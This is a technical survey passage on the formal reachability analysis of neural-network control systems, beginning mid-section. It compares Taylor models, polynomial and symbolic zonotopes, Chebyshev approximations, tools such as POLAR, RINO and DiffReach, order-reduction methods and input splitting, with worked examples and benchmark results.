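For example, let x lie within ±0.1, and let a quantity equal 1 + x with an error of up to ±0.01. Squaring it and keeping terms up to degree 1 gives the polynomial 1 + 2x. The new interval has to cover x², which lies between 0 and 0.01; the old error times 2(1 + x), which lies within ±0.022; and the squared error, which interval multiplication bounds by ±0.0001. Adding these bounds gives an interval from −0.0221 to 0.0321. Errors grow in this way at each multiplication, even though the polynomial part remains accurate.

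Taylor models suit differential equations because integrating a polynomial gives another polynomial. For dx/dt = −x² with initial state x₀, the tool starts with the guess x = x₀, substitutes it into the right-hand side, and integrates over the time τ to get x₀ − x₀²τ. Repeating the step adds the term x₀³τ². Once the polynomial has enough terms, the tool looks for an error interval that the same integration step maps into itself, which proves that the true solution lies within that interval of the polynomial. The result, called a flowpipe, covers every moment of the time step.

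Flow*, a widely used tool for nonlinear systems, computes flowpipes of this kind. JuliaReach also computes them for the plant but passes zonotopes through the network, so it must convert between the two set representations in every control period.

*POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) uses Taylor models for both the controller and the plant. It expresses the controls as a polynomial in the run's initial state plus an error interval. It then computes the plant's flowpipe from the current state and control, again as a polynomial in the initial state plus an error interval. The flowpipe therefore bounds the later state for each initial state separately, as well as the set of all later states.

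A Taylor expansion needs derivatives, and ReLU has none at zero. POLAR can instead use a Bernstein polynomial, a smooth weighted average of the function's values at equally spaced points. For a convex function such as ReLU, this polynomial never lies below the function, and for ReLU the gap is largest at zero. Shifting the polynomial down by half that gap makes the largest errors above and below equal. On the interval from −1 to 1, the degree-2 Bernstein polynomial for ReLU is (z + 1)²/4, the same curve that Kochdumper and colleagues use.

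POLAR also reduces the wrapping effect on error intervals as they pass through the network's weights. It multiplies the weight matrices first and applies the product to the original box, instead of enclosing the error in a new box at every layer. For example, two rotations by 45 degrees combine into a rotation by 90 degrees, which leaves a square error set unchanged.

### How the two representations differ

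Kochdumper and Althoff show that any set described by a Taylor model can be represented exactly as a polynomial zonotope. The conversion rescales each variable to [−1, 1] and turns the error interval into independent generators along the axes. In practice, tools that use the two representations differ in what they store and how they handle the error.

| | Polynomial zonotope | Taylor model |
|---|---|---|
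| Curved part | Dependent generators and a table of exponents | One polynomial per state variable |
| Variables | Coefficients between −1 and 1 | Usually the initial state and time |
| Error part | Zonotope | One interval per state variable |
| Usual way to bound the range | Enclose the set in a zonotope | Interval arithmetic, or a grid over the variables |

Unlike a box, a zonotope error part can rotate without growing. Kochdumper and colleagues found in tests on small random networks that Taylor models followed the curved output sets less closely than polynomial zonotopes did. They attribute this to the error interval growing faster and to the use of Taylor expansions where a least-squares fit would be closer.

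### The limit of a Taylor expansion

A Taylor polynomial matches a function's value and derivatives at one point, normally the centre of the current range. It is extremely accurate near that point, but Xie and Alanwar prove that matching only one point causes problems when the range is wide.

The function 1/(1 + x²) shows why. Its graph is a smooth bump, and its Taylor series at 0 is 1 − x² + x⁴ − x⁶ + ⋯. At x = 2 the terms have sizes 1, 4, 16 and 64, so adding more of them makes the approximation worse. The series converges only for x between −1 and 1, although nothing unusual happens to the graph at those points.

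The cause is that the function becomes infinite when x² = −1, which is true of the imaginary numbers i and −i but of no real number. These numbers can be drawn as points in a plane, with the real numbers on a horizontal line and i one unit above 0. The size of each term in the series depends only on the distance from the centre, so if the series converged at a real point farther away than i, it would also converge at i, where the function has no finite value. The series therefore cannot converge at any point farther from the centre than the nearest such point, called a singularity.

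For the sigmoid centred at 0, the nearest singularities are π ≈ 3.14 above and below the real line. For tanh, the distance is half that. If a controller uses a sigmoid to switch between two modes, making the switch ten times as sharp reduces the distance to a tenth. The limit is tightest when the set is centred on the switching point, where the controller's output is most sensitive to the state.

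A Chebyshev approximation instead matches the function at points spread over the whole range, more densely near the ends. For a Taylor series to converge over the whole range, the range must fit inside a disc in the complex plane that contains no singularities, and a wider range needs a taller disc. A Chebyshev approximation needs only a singularity-free ellipse around the range, which can be as flat as necessary, so a singularity close to the real line slows convergence but does not prevent it.

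Xie and Alanwar measured the largest error of each polynomial for the sigmoid on the interval from −4 to 4, which extends beyond the Taylor limit of 3.14:

| Degree | Taylor | Bernstein | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.059 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.019 | 5.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The sigmoid's values lie between 0 and 1, so an error of 2.1 makes the Taylor bound useless. At x = 4, the Taylor terms in x, x³, x⁵ and x⁷ have sizes 1.00, 1.33, 2.13 and 3.45. Each extra degree of the Chebyshev polynomial roughly halves its error. When the range is much wider than the distance to the singularity, the degree needed grows roughly in proportion to the width.

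By the theorem, if the range extends farther from its centre than the nearest singularity, the Taylor error eventually grows without limit as the degree rises, so a higher degree cannot make the bound precise. Over such a range, a low-degree Taylor polynomial still gives a valid but very loose bound, like the 0.82 in the table.

### Effects on closed loops

In closed-loop tests, Xie and Alanwar compared Taylor and Chebyshev approximations while keeping the polynomial zonotopes and the rest of the program the same. The task was to show that both state variables stay within ±3.2 for 100 steps and end within ±0.5. The degree-4 Taylor version broke down at step 17 on an oscillator whose damping contains 1/(1 + x²), and at step 21 on one whose damping changes through a sharp sigmoid. The Chebyshev version proved both properties for both oscillators from the same initial sets.

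Chebyshev polynomials could usually handle only modestly larger initial sets than Taylor polynomials. At degree 4, the sets were 1.07 to 1.22 times as wide on a pendulum and the two kinds of oscillator. On TORA, a benchmark in which a moving mass stabilises a cart, they were 1.34 times as wide with a sigmoid controller and 1.67 times as wide with a tanh controller. An earlier version of the experiment had shown larger gains on some systems because its Taylor error bounds were looser than necessary. Wrapping partly limits the remaining gains, because the program stores accumulated errors in a box that eventually grows too large with either polynomial.

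In some of these cases, splitting the initial set is an alternative that takes little computation. On the oscillator with rational damping, two Taylor runs covered an initial set that a single Chebyshev run could barely handle. All these proofs are for discrete-time models, so a proof for the continuous plant would also need to bound the time-discretisation error and cover the states between steps.

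For several kinds of problem, the choice of polynomial makes little or no difference:

- **Polynomial plants.** No approximation is necessary, and 280 paired runs gave identical sets.
- **Sine, cosine and exponential functions.** They have no singularities, and Chebyshev can at most double the permitted width.
- **Singularities on the real line.** For a gravity model, the gain in width was 2 percent.
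- **ReLU controllers.** The theorem does not apply to their kinks, and the closed-loop test showed no gain.
- **Small sets.** On the standard TORA problem, the two versions agreed to eight significant digits. They separated only when the initial set was many times wider.

### The cost of curves

Curved sets accumulate terms with each layer. Squaring an expression with 20 terms gives up to 210 different products, and squaring the result gives up to 22,155. Many products have the same exponents and can merge, but the number of possible terms still grows quickly. Three layers with quadratic fits give polynomials of degree 8, which can have up to 3,003 terms in six variables and 125,970 in twelve.

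The original form of polynomial zonotopes stored a generator for every possible term up to the chosen degree. With 20 coefficients and degree 10, that meant 30,045,015 generators. The sparse form that Kochdumper and Althoff introduced stores only the terms that occur, but tools still have to move small terms into the error part occasionally, which loses some of the set's curved shape.

Bounding the range is the other main cost, because every neuron needs bounds on its input and every safety check needs a support function value. The usual method replaces each product of α's with a new independent coefficient between −1 and 1, or between 0 and 1 if all the exponents are even. In the example with α₁³α₂, the sum x₁ + x₂ equals

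8 + 2α₁ + 3α₂ + 4α₁³α₂ + β₁

Treating the terms as independent gives a minimum of 8 − 2 − 3 − 4 − 1 = −2. The true minimum is 2, because the three negative terms cannot all reach their lowest values together. A tool using the bound of −2 could not show that the set avoids the region x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, even though it does.

*On the Difficulty of Intersection Checking with Polynomial Zonotopes* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) proves that computing the exact minimum is NP-hard, even when every term is a product of just two coefficients. The proof uses a problem known to be hard, dividing the nodes of a graph into two groups with as few edges as possible inside a group. Each node gets a coefficient of 1 or −1 according to its group, and each edge adds half the product of its two nodes' coefficients to a sum. Minimising that sum solves the grouping problem.

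Tools therefore split a set when its bound is too loose, but a split can make the bound worse at first. For example, when α is between −1 and 1, α² ranges from 0 to 1, and the usual method finds this range exactly. If a tool splits the set at α = 0, it rewrites α on the positive half as (1 + α)/2, where the new α is again between −1 and 1. The square becomes ¼ + ½α + ¼α², and the method now gives a range of −¼ to 1.

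Huang, Luo and colleagues prove that the bounds converge if the algorithm keeps splitting along every coefficient in turn. One set from a linear system with uncertain parameters had about 50 dependent coefficients, so even one full round would create 2⁵⁰ pieces. In *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2024), plotting such a set by splitting took around two hours, and the plotted region could still be far larger than the set itself.

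Chebyshev approximations can make this problem worse. The polynomial 16α⁵ − 20α³ + 5α stays between −1 and 1, but bounding its terms separately gives ±41. With the coefficients that Xie and Alanwar list for the sigmoid on [−4, 4], bounding the terms up to degree 7 separately gives a range of about −2.8 to 3.8, although the polynomial itself stays close to the sigmoid's values. A tool can avoid much of this overestimation by using the known limits of the sigmoid, or by bounding the Chebyshev terms before expanding them into powers.

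## Keeping state and control linked from step to step

However closely a set fits the possible states, the analysis can still fail if it treats the control as independent of them. One state variable is enough to show this. Let

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), with u(t) = −0.5 x(t)

and let x start between −1 and 1. Substituting the controller into the plant gives x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t), so the reachable set halves at every step. Suppose an analysis instead computes the range of u, which is ±0.5, and adds it to the range of x by a Minkowski sum. It gets ±1.5, because it pairs x = 1 with u = 0.5, a control that the network outputs only at x = −1. At every later step, the computed set again grows by half.

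If the measurement has noise v of magnitude at most 0.1, the controller becomes u = −0.5(x + v). When the analysis keeps the link between state and control, the half-width r becomes 0.5r + 0.05 at each step and settles at 0.1. Without the link, r becomes 1.5r + 0.05 and grows without bound.

| Step | Linked | Unlinked | Linked, with noise | Unlinked, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
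| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.55 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.325 | 2.375 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 7.6 | 0.128 | 8.25 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 57.7 | 0.101 | 63.3 |

Both ranges were exact before the addition, so the whole excess comes from the dependency problem. The simplest case is x − x, which is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2] for x in [−1, 1]. A better set shape would not help here, because every bounded convex set in one dimension is an interval.

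A stronger controller can make the error worse. With u = −kx for a positive k, each step multiplies the width of the true set by |1 − k|, but multiplies the width of the set computed without the link by 1 + k. At k = 1, the real system reaches the origin in one step, while the computed set doubles in width.

### How exchanging sets breaks the link

Many tools combine a network verifier with a separate plant analyser. In each control period, the plant analyser passes a set of states to the verifier, which returns a set of controls. Even if both sets are exact, the set of controls does not record which state leads to which control.

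The two programs also tend to store sets differently, so each exchange requires a conversion. Converting through a box also destroys the relations among the state variables. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* (Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe, 2021) describes how these losses accumulate until the result is useless. Its example is NNV, which at the time combined CORA for the plant with star sets for the network. On a benchmark in which a network steers a unicycle, NNV's sets quickly became imprecise, and the tool ran out of memory before finishing.

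Reach-LP preserves the link between state and control within a step by substituting CROWN's linear bounds into the plant equation. But it then encloses the next states in a new box or polytope, and so, as Trapiello and colleagues note, it loses the dependencies between one step and the next.

### Converting between zonotopes and Taylor models

Schilling and colleagues wanted to use Taylor models for the plant and DeepZ's zonotopes for the network, with few changes to the existing tools. A general zonotope has no exact Taylor model, because in n dimensions a Taylor model here has only n variables, plus one error interval per coordinate. They therefore use a structured zonotope, whose generator matrix has the form [M D], where M contains n arbitrary generators and D is diagonal, so its n generators lie along the axes.

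To convert a Taylor model into this form, the algorithm copies the constant terms into the centre and the linear coefficients into M. It bounds the remaining polynomial terms by intervals, adds the error interval, and stores the total in D. One of the paper's examples has no error interval and the polynomials

p₁ = 1.7 − 0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.6x₁²

p₂ = 1.2 + 0.3x₁ + 0.8x₂ + 0.6x₂²

with both variables between −1 and 1. Each squared term lies between 0 and 0.6, which is 0.3 ± 0.3. The zonotope therefore has centre (2.0, 1.5) and generators (−0.5, 0.3), (0.4, 0.8), (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.3). Its area is 4.84, compared with 6.72 for the smallest box around it.

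The reverse conversion is exact. M supplies the linear coefficients and D the error interval, which gives

2.0 − 0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂ ± 0.3 and 1.5 + 0.3x₁ + 0.8x₂ ± 0.3

The squared terms are gone, but this matters less than it seems because the algorithm does not use the converted set as its new state set. In each control period it does the following:

1. Evaluate the plant's Taylor model at the sampling instant.
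2. Convert a copy to a structured zonotope and pass it through the network.
3. Reduce the output to a structured zonotope and convert it to a Taylor model of the controls.
4. Replace only the control part of the previous model, leaving the state part as it was.
5. Compute the plant's motion until the next sampling instant.

The state part keeps its curved terms and the relations among the state variables, and the conversion loses accuracy only in the controls.

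In 2021, Schilling and colleagues ran the JuliaReach implementation of this method on problems from that year's tool competition. They compared it with Sherlock, which approximates a ReLU network by a polynomial and so can preserve dependencies without changing representation. Run times are in seconds, measured on a laptop.

| Problem | Controls | Control periods | Sherlock | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
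| Unicycle | 2 | 50 | 526 | 93 |
| TORA | 1 | 20 | 30 | 2,040 |
| Cruise control | 1 | 50 | 4 | 1 |
| Single pendulum | 1 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Double pendulum | 2 | 20 | Failed after 6 | 4 |
| Airplane | 6 | 20 | Failed after 169 | 29 |

JuliaReach was the first tool to analyse all the competition's problems. Sherlock has to treat each control separately, which slows it down and, in the last two rows, made its sets diverge. On the double pendulum, they diverged after seven control periods even when the user split every dimension of the initial set into 30,000 pieces.

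The last four rows compare only the computation of reachable sets. Sherlock required a ReLU in the output layer, so Schilling and colleagues changed those controllers, which then no longer met the original requirements. JuliaReach also needed splitting on the first two problems, into 24 pieces for the unicycle and many more for TORA, because the zonotope bounds on the network were too coarse.

Trapiello and colleagues point out that this method preserves linear relations when a set moves between the tools, but still breaks the dependency between the network's input and its output. The Taylor model of the controls has its own variables, so in the opening example, u would become 0.5 times a new variable, and the computed set would still grow by half at every step.

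### Symbolic zonotopes

A symbolic zonotope closes this gap by giving every source of uncertainty a named symbol. Trapiello and colleagues write it as c + R s, where s is a list of symbols, each standing for an unknown number between −1 and 1. Each column of R has an integer label that identifies its symbol. Adding two symbolic zonotopes means adding the columns with matching labels and appending the others. So s₁ − s₁ is 0, whereas s₁ − s₂ ranges from −2 to 2.

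In the opening example with noise, let s₁ be the initial state and let s₂ and s₃ be the noise in the first two measurements. Then:

x(0) = s₁

u(0) = −0.5s₁ − 0.05s₂

x(1) = 0.5s₁ − 0.05s₂

x(2) = 0.25s₁ − 0.025s₂ − 0.05s₃

Adding the absolute values of the coefficients gives half-widths of 0.55 and 0.325, as in the linked column of the first table.

A neural network works the same way, except that every unstable ReLU and every smooth neuron adds a symbol for its approximation error. Nonlinear functions in the plant add symbols too. Trapiello and colleagues illustrate this with the plant x(t+1) = sin(x) − u + 0.1w, where x lies between 0 and 1:

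- The state is 0.5 + 0.5s₁.
- The network's output is 0.1 + 0.2s₁ − 0.1s₂.
- The sine is 0.45 + 0.42s₁ + 0.03s₄.
- The disturbance w is s₅.

Combining them gives a next state of 0.35 + 0.22s₁ + 0.1s₂ + 0.03s₄ + 0.1s₅, with a half-width of 0.45. Adding the separate ranges of the sine, the control and the disturbance instead gives a half-width of 0.85.

The method verified both TORA and the unicycle without splitting. TORA took 0.18 seconds with time steps of 0.01 seconds, and 1.5 seconds with 20,000 steps of 0.001 seconds. The unicycle took 21.4 seconds with the finer step. Both this method and JuliaReach use DeepZ's formulas for ReLU, so keeping state and control linked through the network probably explains much of the improvement over the 2,040 and 93 seconds above. But the comparison is not like for like, because Trapiello and colleagues analysed discrete-time versions of the plants, which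 avoids the work of bounding the continuous motion between steps. They also could not verify a double pendulum with a larger initial set unless they split that set.

Other set representations use the same labels. Kochdumper and Althoff attach identification numbers to the coefficients of polynomial zonotopes for this purpose. *Reachability Analysis of ARMAX Models* (2023) uses symbolic zonotopes for models in which each output depends on several past outputs, inputs and disturbances. In these models, the same uncertain value enters the calculation repeatedly, and ordinary zonotopes would treat it as a new value each time.

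Labels also make the result reusable. *Utilizing Dependencies to Obtain Subsets of Reachable Sets* (2019) shows that if every operation preserves dependencies, restricting the initial state's coefficients in the final set gives the states reachable from part of the initial set. In the noiseless opening example, the fifth state is 0.031s₁, so limiting s₁ to between 0 and 1 gives the range 0 to 0.031 without a new analysis.

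### RINO

Goubault and Putot's tool RINO removes the exchange of sets. It represents every quantity by an affine form, which is a constant plus a weighted sum of shared symbols, and treats the network as a function inside the plant equations. The control and the state therefore use the same symbols throughout, including in the Taylor expansion of the plant's motion in time.

Goubault and Putot compared RINO with Verisig 2.0, which passes Taylor models through the network, and ReachNN*, which approximates the network by Bernstein polynomials. Both of these tools use Flow* for the plant. On seven systems with sigmoid or tanh controllers, most of them tested with both, RINO was between 9 and 501 times as fast according to the paper's table, although the text gives a range of 13 to 638.5. RINO's times include the inner approximations, which the other two tools do not compute.

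The final ranges from Verisig 2.0 were between 0.6 and 2.9 times as wide as RINO's, depending on the variable, so neither tool was always tighter. ReachNN* gave wider ranges for every variable but one, by a factor of up to 14. It ran out of memory on TORA and out of time on the cruise-control problem.

Shorter time steps did not always tighten RINO's ranges, because every step adds new approximation errors. On one problem with two state variables and a tanh controller, cutting the step from 0.05 to 0.01 doubled the width of the first variable's final range and more than quadrupled that of the second. RINO also requires differentiable activation functions, which excludes ReLU.

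### DiffReach

DiffReach (2026) keeps linear dependencies while using CROWN to bound the network's output. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* presents it for robots that must plan while they move, so it runs on a graphics processor and can compute derivatives of its bounds.

Ordinary Taylor models are awkward on such processors because the number of polynomial terms varies. DiffReach fixes the form in advance:

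F(z) = c + Az + I, or F(z) = c + Az + Bτz + I

Here z contains one variable per state dimension plus time, τ is the time within the current step, and I is an error interval for each coordinate. The second form can represent a little curvature. Storage grows with the square of the number of state variables, whereas for a full quadratic form it would grow with the cube.

CROWN's lower and upper linear functions generally have different slopes, but DiffReach forces the slopes to be equal. The bounds then differ only by a constant, so they form a linear Taylor model that the plant calculation can use directly. Forcing equal slopes can loosen the bounds, because CROWN can no longer set each slope separately.

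In the other direction, DiffReach puts a linear layer in front of the network, as one can for a zonotope. The layer computes c + Az + r, where r covers the error interval, and CROWN runs over the boxes that contain z and r. If the state has the extra term Bτz, DiffReach first encloses that term in an interval. The resulting control is a linear function of the same z as the state, so their z terms can cancel in the plant equation.

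The paper criticises earlier combinations of Taylor models and network bounds, including POLAR and CROWN-Reach, for typically converting Taylor models to intervals before passing them to the network. This criticism is fair when CROWN is run on a plain box, but it does not apply to POLAR, which passes Taylor models through the network itself.

The largest test had 72 state variables and 18 controls, and modelled six quadrotors with a spring-like pull towards the centre of the group. Positions and velocities were uncertain by 0.05. Computing 100 steps of 0.02 seconds took 0.198 seconds on one RTX 4090 graphics card, compared with 0.140 seconds for a single quadrotor with 12 state variables. The position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 simulated samples, which somewhat overstates how much wider they were than the true ranges.

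A robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables was harder. After 100 steps, the computed ranges for the position of the arm's tip were 1.75 and 1.96 times as wide as the sampled ranges, and computing them took 0.053 seconds. Cutting the initial set into 512 pieces reduced these ratios to 1.53 and 1.44 but increased the computation time to 0.385 seconds.

In a test with a neural model of the plant, DiffReach was about 100 times faster than running CROWN on all ten steps as a single computation, but its sets were slightly larger. On a quadrotor, immrax was a little faster than DiffReach but gave much looser sets, and up to 95 percent of its runs ended in numerical overflow.

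Linear links did not keep the computed sets tight over long runs. For a neural quadrotor controller in continuous time, the median volume ratio between computed and sampled sets rose from 1.9 to 18.6 when the run became five times as long. That median excludes the 42 percent of runs whose computed sets became infinite. Errors that are not linear in z go into the interval I without a record of their source.

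DiffReach starts from a box around the state estimate, which discards any correlation between the estimation errors. Linking state and control in later steps cannot restore that correlation. The representation does not require a box, since the matrix A can describe a tilted parallelotope just as easily.

### When a quantity needs a new symbol

Using the same symbol in two quantities assumes that both depend on the same unknown number. If that assumption is false, the computed set can leave out states the system can reach, and the proof is unsound.

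| Uncertain quantity | Correct symbol |
|---|---|
| Initial state | Same symbols for the whole run |
| Constant sensor offset or unknown mass | Same symbol for the whole run |
| Control held between samples | Same expression until the next sample |
| Gusts and electronic noise | New symbol at every step |
| Approximation error of a neuron or plant function | New symbol at every evaluation |

The last two kinds of symbol also persist once introduced. The symbol for the first gust remains in every later state that the gust affects, but the second gust requires a new symbol.

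Trapiello and colleagues give an example of a held control, in which the plant takes two steps during one control period:

x(1) = −x(0) + u

x(2) = −x(1) + u

The control cancels over the two steps, so x(2) equals x(0). If x(0) and u each lie between −1 and 1, x(2) also lies between −1 and 1, but an analysis that adds the separate ranges gives −3 to 3. That wider range would be correct if u could change freely between the two steps, and using the same symbol for u in both steps would then wrongly exclude two thirds of it.

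This mistake would not show up in the opening example. A program that used s₂ for every measurement would still find that the half-width settles at 0.1, because the noise terms all have the same sign. With the gain of 1.5 from the earlier comparison of fixed and fresh noise, the signs alternate, and the program would compute a limit of 0.1 instead of 0.3.

Tools therefore need a way to remove links deliberately. *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* defines an operation called FRESH, which replaces some or all of a set's labels with new ones. It can keep, for example, the labels of a parameter that stays constant throughout the run.

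The paper illustrates the effect with a square S of half-width 1 and a matrix A that rotates the plane by 45 degrees and stretches it by √2. Adding S to its image AS with both links intact gives a set of area 20. Removing one link gives an area of 24, and removing both, as a Minkowski sum does, gives 28. An unnecessary new symbol only makes the set larger, so an analyst who is unsure whether two quantities share a value should use separate symbols, although each new symbol adds another generator to store.

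## Reducing generators and splitting the set

After choosing a shape, the analyst can still trade precision against computing time. Order reduction replaces a set with a slightly larger one that has fewer generators, so later steps take less time. Splitting the initial set into pieces and analysing each one separately takes longer but gives tighter results.

### How fast generators accumulate

Suppose a plant has six state variables, a new disturbance acts on each of them at every step, and the controller has 64 unstable neurons. Each step then adds six generators for the disturbances and 64 for the neurons. After 50 steps, the zonotope has 3,500 generators in addition to the initial ones, which take 21,000 numbers to store. Every step passes all the existing generators through the network, so the total work grows with the square of the number of steps.

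The number of generators grows much faster when the plant model is uncertain too. *Orthogonal Transformations for Efficient Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) studies linear plants known only from noisy recordings. It encloses all the plant models that fit the data in a matrix zonotope, whose centre and generators are matrices. This matrix zonotope has one generator for every pair of a noise generator and a data point, and each step combines every matrix generator with every state generator. With two noise generators, 50 data points and a known input, a state set that starts with two generators has 304 after one step and more than three million after three.

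### Boxing, rotating and absorbing

Girard's method reduces a zonotope in n dimensions to ρn generators:

1. Sort the generators by size and keep the largest (ρ − 1)n.
2. Add up the absolute values of the others, coordinate by coordinate. These sums are the half-widths of a box that encloses their combined effect.
3. Add one generator along each axis with the corresponding half-width.

Xie and Alanwar measure a generator's size by its Euclidean length. *RAZeR* (Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner, 2026) attributes this rule to Combastel. Another common rule subtracts the generator's maximum norm from its 1-norm. The difference is zero for a generator that lies along an axis, and a box represents such a generator exactly.

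Suppose a zonotope has two large generators, (3, 1) and (−1, 2), and three small ones, (0.4, 0.4), (0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3). To reduce the five generators to four, Girard's method keeps the large ones and replaces the small ones with the bounding box of the zonotope they generate, which has generators (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9).

A method based on principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the small generators are longest overall and aligns the box with it. In this example, that direction is the diagonal, and the new generators are (0.9, 0.9) and (0.1, −0.1).

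Scott's method instead writes each small generator as a combination of the large ones, then lengthens the large ones to absorb it. In the example, this leaves only two generators, (3, 1) lengthened by 39 percent and (−1, 2) by 26 percent.

| Method | Generators | Area | Half-width of x₁ | Half-width of x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original zonotope | 5 | 46.5 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| Girard | 4 | 56.4 | 4.9 | 6.8 |
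| PCA | 4 | 48.7 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Scott | 2 | 48.8 | 5.4 | 6.5 |

Girard's box keeps the range of each coordinate exact but loses the information that the small errors nearly all lie along the diagonal. It therefore widens the range of the difference between the two coordinates, which is a problem if the controller uses that difference. The PCA box keeps the range of the difference exact and slightly widens the range of each coordinate. Absorption adds little area here because the large generators are almost perpendicular, but it widens the ranges of both x₁ and the difference. Girard's method would have to box all the generators to get down to two, which would give an area of 76.4.

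Xie and Alanwar prove that boxing in any rotated coordinate system is sound, and that the PCA directions minimise an upper bound on the volume of the box, though not always the volume itself. For example, with the generators (1, 0) and (0, 1), PCA can return any pair of perpendicular directions, and a box turned by 45 degrees has twice the area of the original square. But in their data-driven experiments, choosing a suitable rotation cut the volumes by an order of magnitude with a similar number of generators.

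Reduction also erases links between quantities, because the new generators need new symbols. If the state and the control both depended on a small generator that was replaced, their shared terms can no longer cancel. In all their closed-loop tests, Trapiello and colleagues limited their symbolic zonotopes to 200 symbols, replacing those with the least effect on the current set.

### Reducing with the next step in mind

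A reduction that looks tight now can be costly after the plant moves. Krsmanović and colleagues measure this for a generator g and the next linear map M by

(sum of the entries of |M||g|) − (sum of the entries of |Mg|)

where the bars take the absolute value of every entry. The first sum gives the total half-widths if the method boxes g before the map, and the second gives them if it does not. For g = (1, 1) and a rotation by 45 degrees, Mg has entries of size 0 and 1.41, but the rotated box has half-widths of 1.41 in both directions. Boxing therefore adds 1.41. For g = (1, 0), it adds nothing.

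RAZeR computes a similar score for absorption. It absorbs each generator for which absorption has the lower score, then applies Girard's method to the rest. If the user replaces M with a matrix of the directions that face the unsafe region, the same rule keeps the extra states away from that region's boundary.

Krsmanović and colleagues tested RAZeR on eleven scenarios with nonlinear plants. It gave tighter final sets than the Girard, Combastel, Scott and PCA methods on almost all of them, but took 10 percent longer on average. Some runs with the older methods failed because the sets grew without limit. RAZeR did worse on two groups of problems, and Krsmanović and colleagues attribute this to poor predictions of the next map. The tests did not include neural controllers, where errors from the activation functions also add generators.

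A single reduction may add very little error. *Robust explicit model predictive control for hybrid linear systems with parameter uncertainties* (2023) reports an average volume error of 0.67 percent and a maximum of 2 percent for Combastel's method on a model of a pendulum that can hit a wall. But an excess of 0.67 percent at every step would compound to 40 percent over 50 steps.

One can also search directly for the best reduced zonotope. *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* minimises an upper bound on the Hausdorff distance, which here is the greatest distance from any point of the new set to the old one. Unlike many standard methods, which allow only certain orders, this works for any number of generators, but it requires solving a series of linear programs. Kousik and colleagues point out that constrained zonotopes need other methods because their coefficients must also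 satisfy equations.

### Why smaller pieces give tighter bounds

Each neuron has a narrower input range over a smaller set, so straight lines fit its activation function better. For a ReLU with inputs between −1 and 1, the upper line lies as much as 0.5 above the graph. Cutting the range at 0 makes the relaxation exact on both sides. Cutting elsewhere can still help. If the range is −1 to 0.5 and the cut is at −0.25, the neuron always outputs 0 in the first piece, and the largest gap falls from 0.33 to 0.17 in the second. For a smooth activation function, halving the range reduces the error to about a quarter.

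A piece with fewer unstable neurons also adds fewer generators. If only 10 of the 64 neurons are unstable, each step adds 16 generators instead of 70, and the method needs less order reduction.

Splitting reduces the wrapping effect but does not stop it. In the earlier example of a square that turns 45 degrees at each step, the box grew from an area of 4 to 1,024 in eight steps. If we first cut the square into 16 smaller squares, the union of their boxes has an area of 90 after eight steps, but each small box still grows by the same factor of 256 as the large one.

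The main drawback of splitting is the number of pieces, since cutting each of n dimensions into k parts gives kⁿ. With four parts per dimension, that is 16 pieces for two state variables, 4,096 for six and 16.8 million for twelve. For their six-variable quadrotor, Everett and colleagues measured computation times of 0.110 seconds with one piece, 0.432 with four and 1.738 with 16. At that rate, 4,096 pieces would take about seven and a half minutes. The 16.8 million pieces for twelve variables would take about three weeks, even if each piece took no longer.

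### Reach-SDP and Reach-LP with 16 pieces

In 2021, Everett and colleagues tested whether Reach-LP, a fast but loose method, could replace the slower, tighter semidefinite method Reach-SDP when combined with splitting. They ran both on the point mass, a standard test problem known as the double integrator, with a controller that had two hidden layers of five ReLU neurons each. The error is again the excess area divided by the area of the smallest box around the simulated states, here after five steps. A second paper by the same group repeated the comparison with a network of the same size.

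| Method | Pieces | Time, first test | Error, first test | Time, second test | Error, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach-SDP | 1 | 20.31 s | 206 | 42.57 s | 207 |
| Reach-SDP | 16 | 347.14 s | 19.35 | 670.26 s | 12 |
| Reach-LP | 1 | 0.63 s | 848 | 0.017 s | 1,590 |
| Reach-LP | 16 | 9.87 s | 19.87 | 0.263 s | 34 |

In the first test, splitting the input set into 16 pieces made Reach-LP, the cruder method, almost as accurate as the slower Reach-SDP with the same number of pieces, in a thirty-fifth of the time. Reach-LP with splitting was also ten times tighter than Reach-SDP without it, and took half the time. But its error of 19.87 means that the computed set was still, on average, about 4.6 times as wide in each direction as it should have been.

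The match was less close in the second test, where Reach-LP with 16 pieces had nearly three times the error of Reach-SDP with 16. But Reach-LP was about 2,500 times faster. In the time Reach-SDP took, it could have analysed some 40,000 pieces, or 200 per dimension, which would probably have made its error smaller than Reach-SDP's. With six state variables, the same 40,000 pieces would allow fewer than six per dimension, so the result is good evidence for splitting on small problems but little evidence about large ones.

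Reach-LP's speed advantage over Reach-SDP is larger on deeper networks. On a network with ten hidden layers of five neurons, Reach-SDP took more than 800 seconds without splitting, while Reach-LP took less than 0.75 seconds.

### Choosing where to cut

Splitting the set into a uniform grid takes as much computation where the bounds are already tight as where they are loose. Everett and colleagues also tried a greedy method. It simulates sample states, finds the piece whose computed set extends farthest beyond the samples, and cuts that piece in half. It stops cutting a piece once its computed sets lie within the range of the samples. The simulations only determine where to cut, so the result remains sound.

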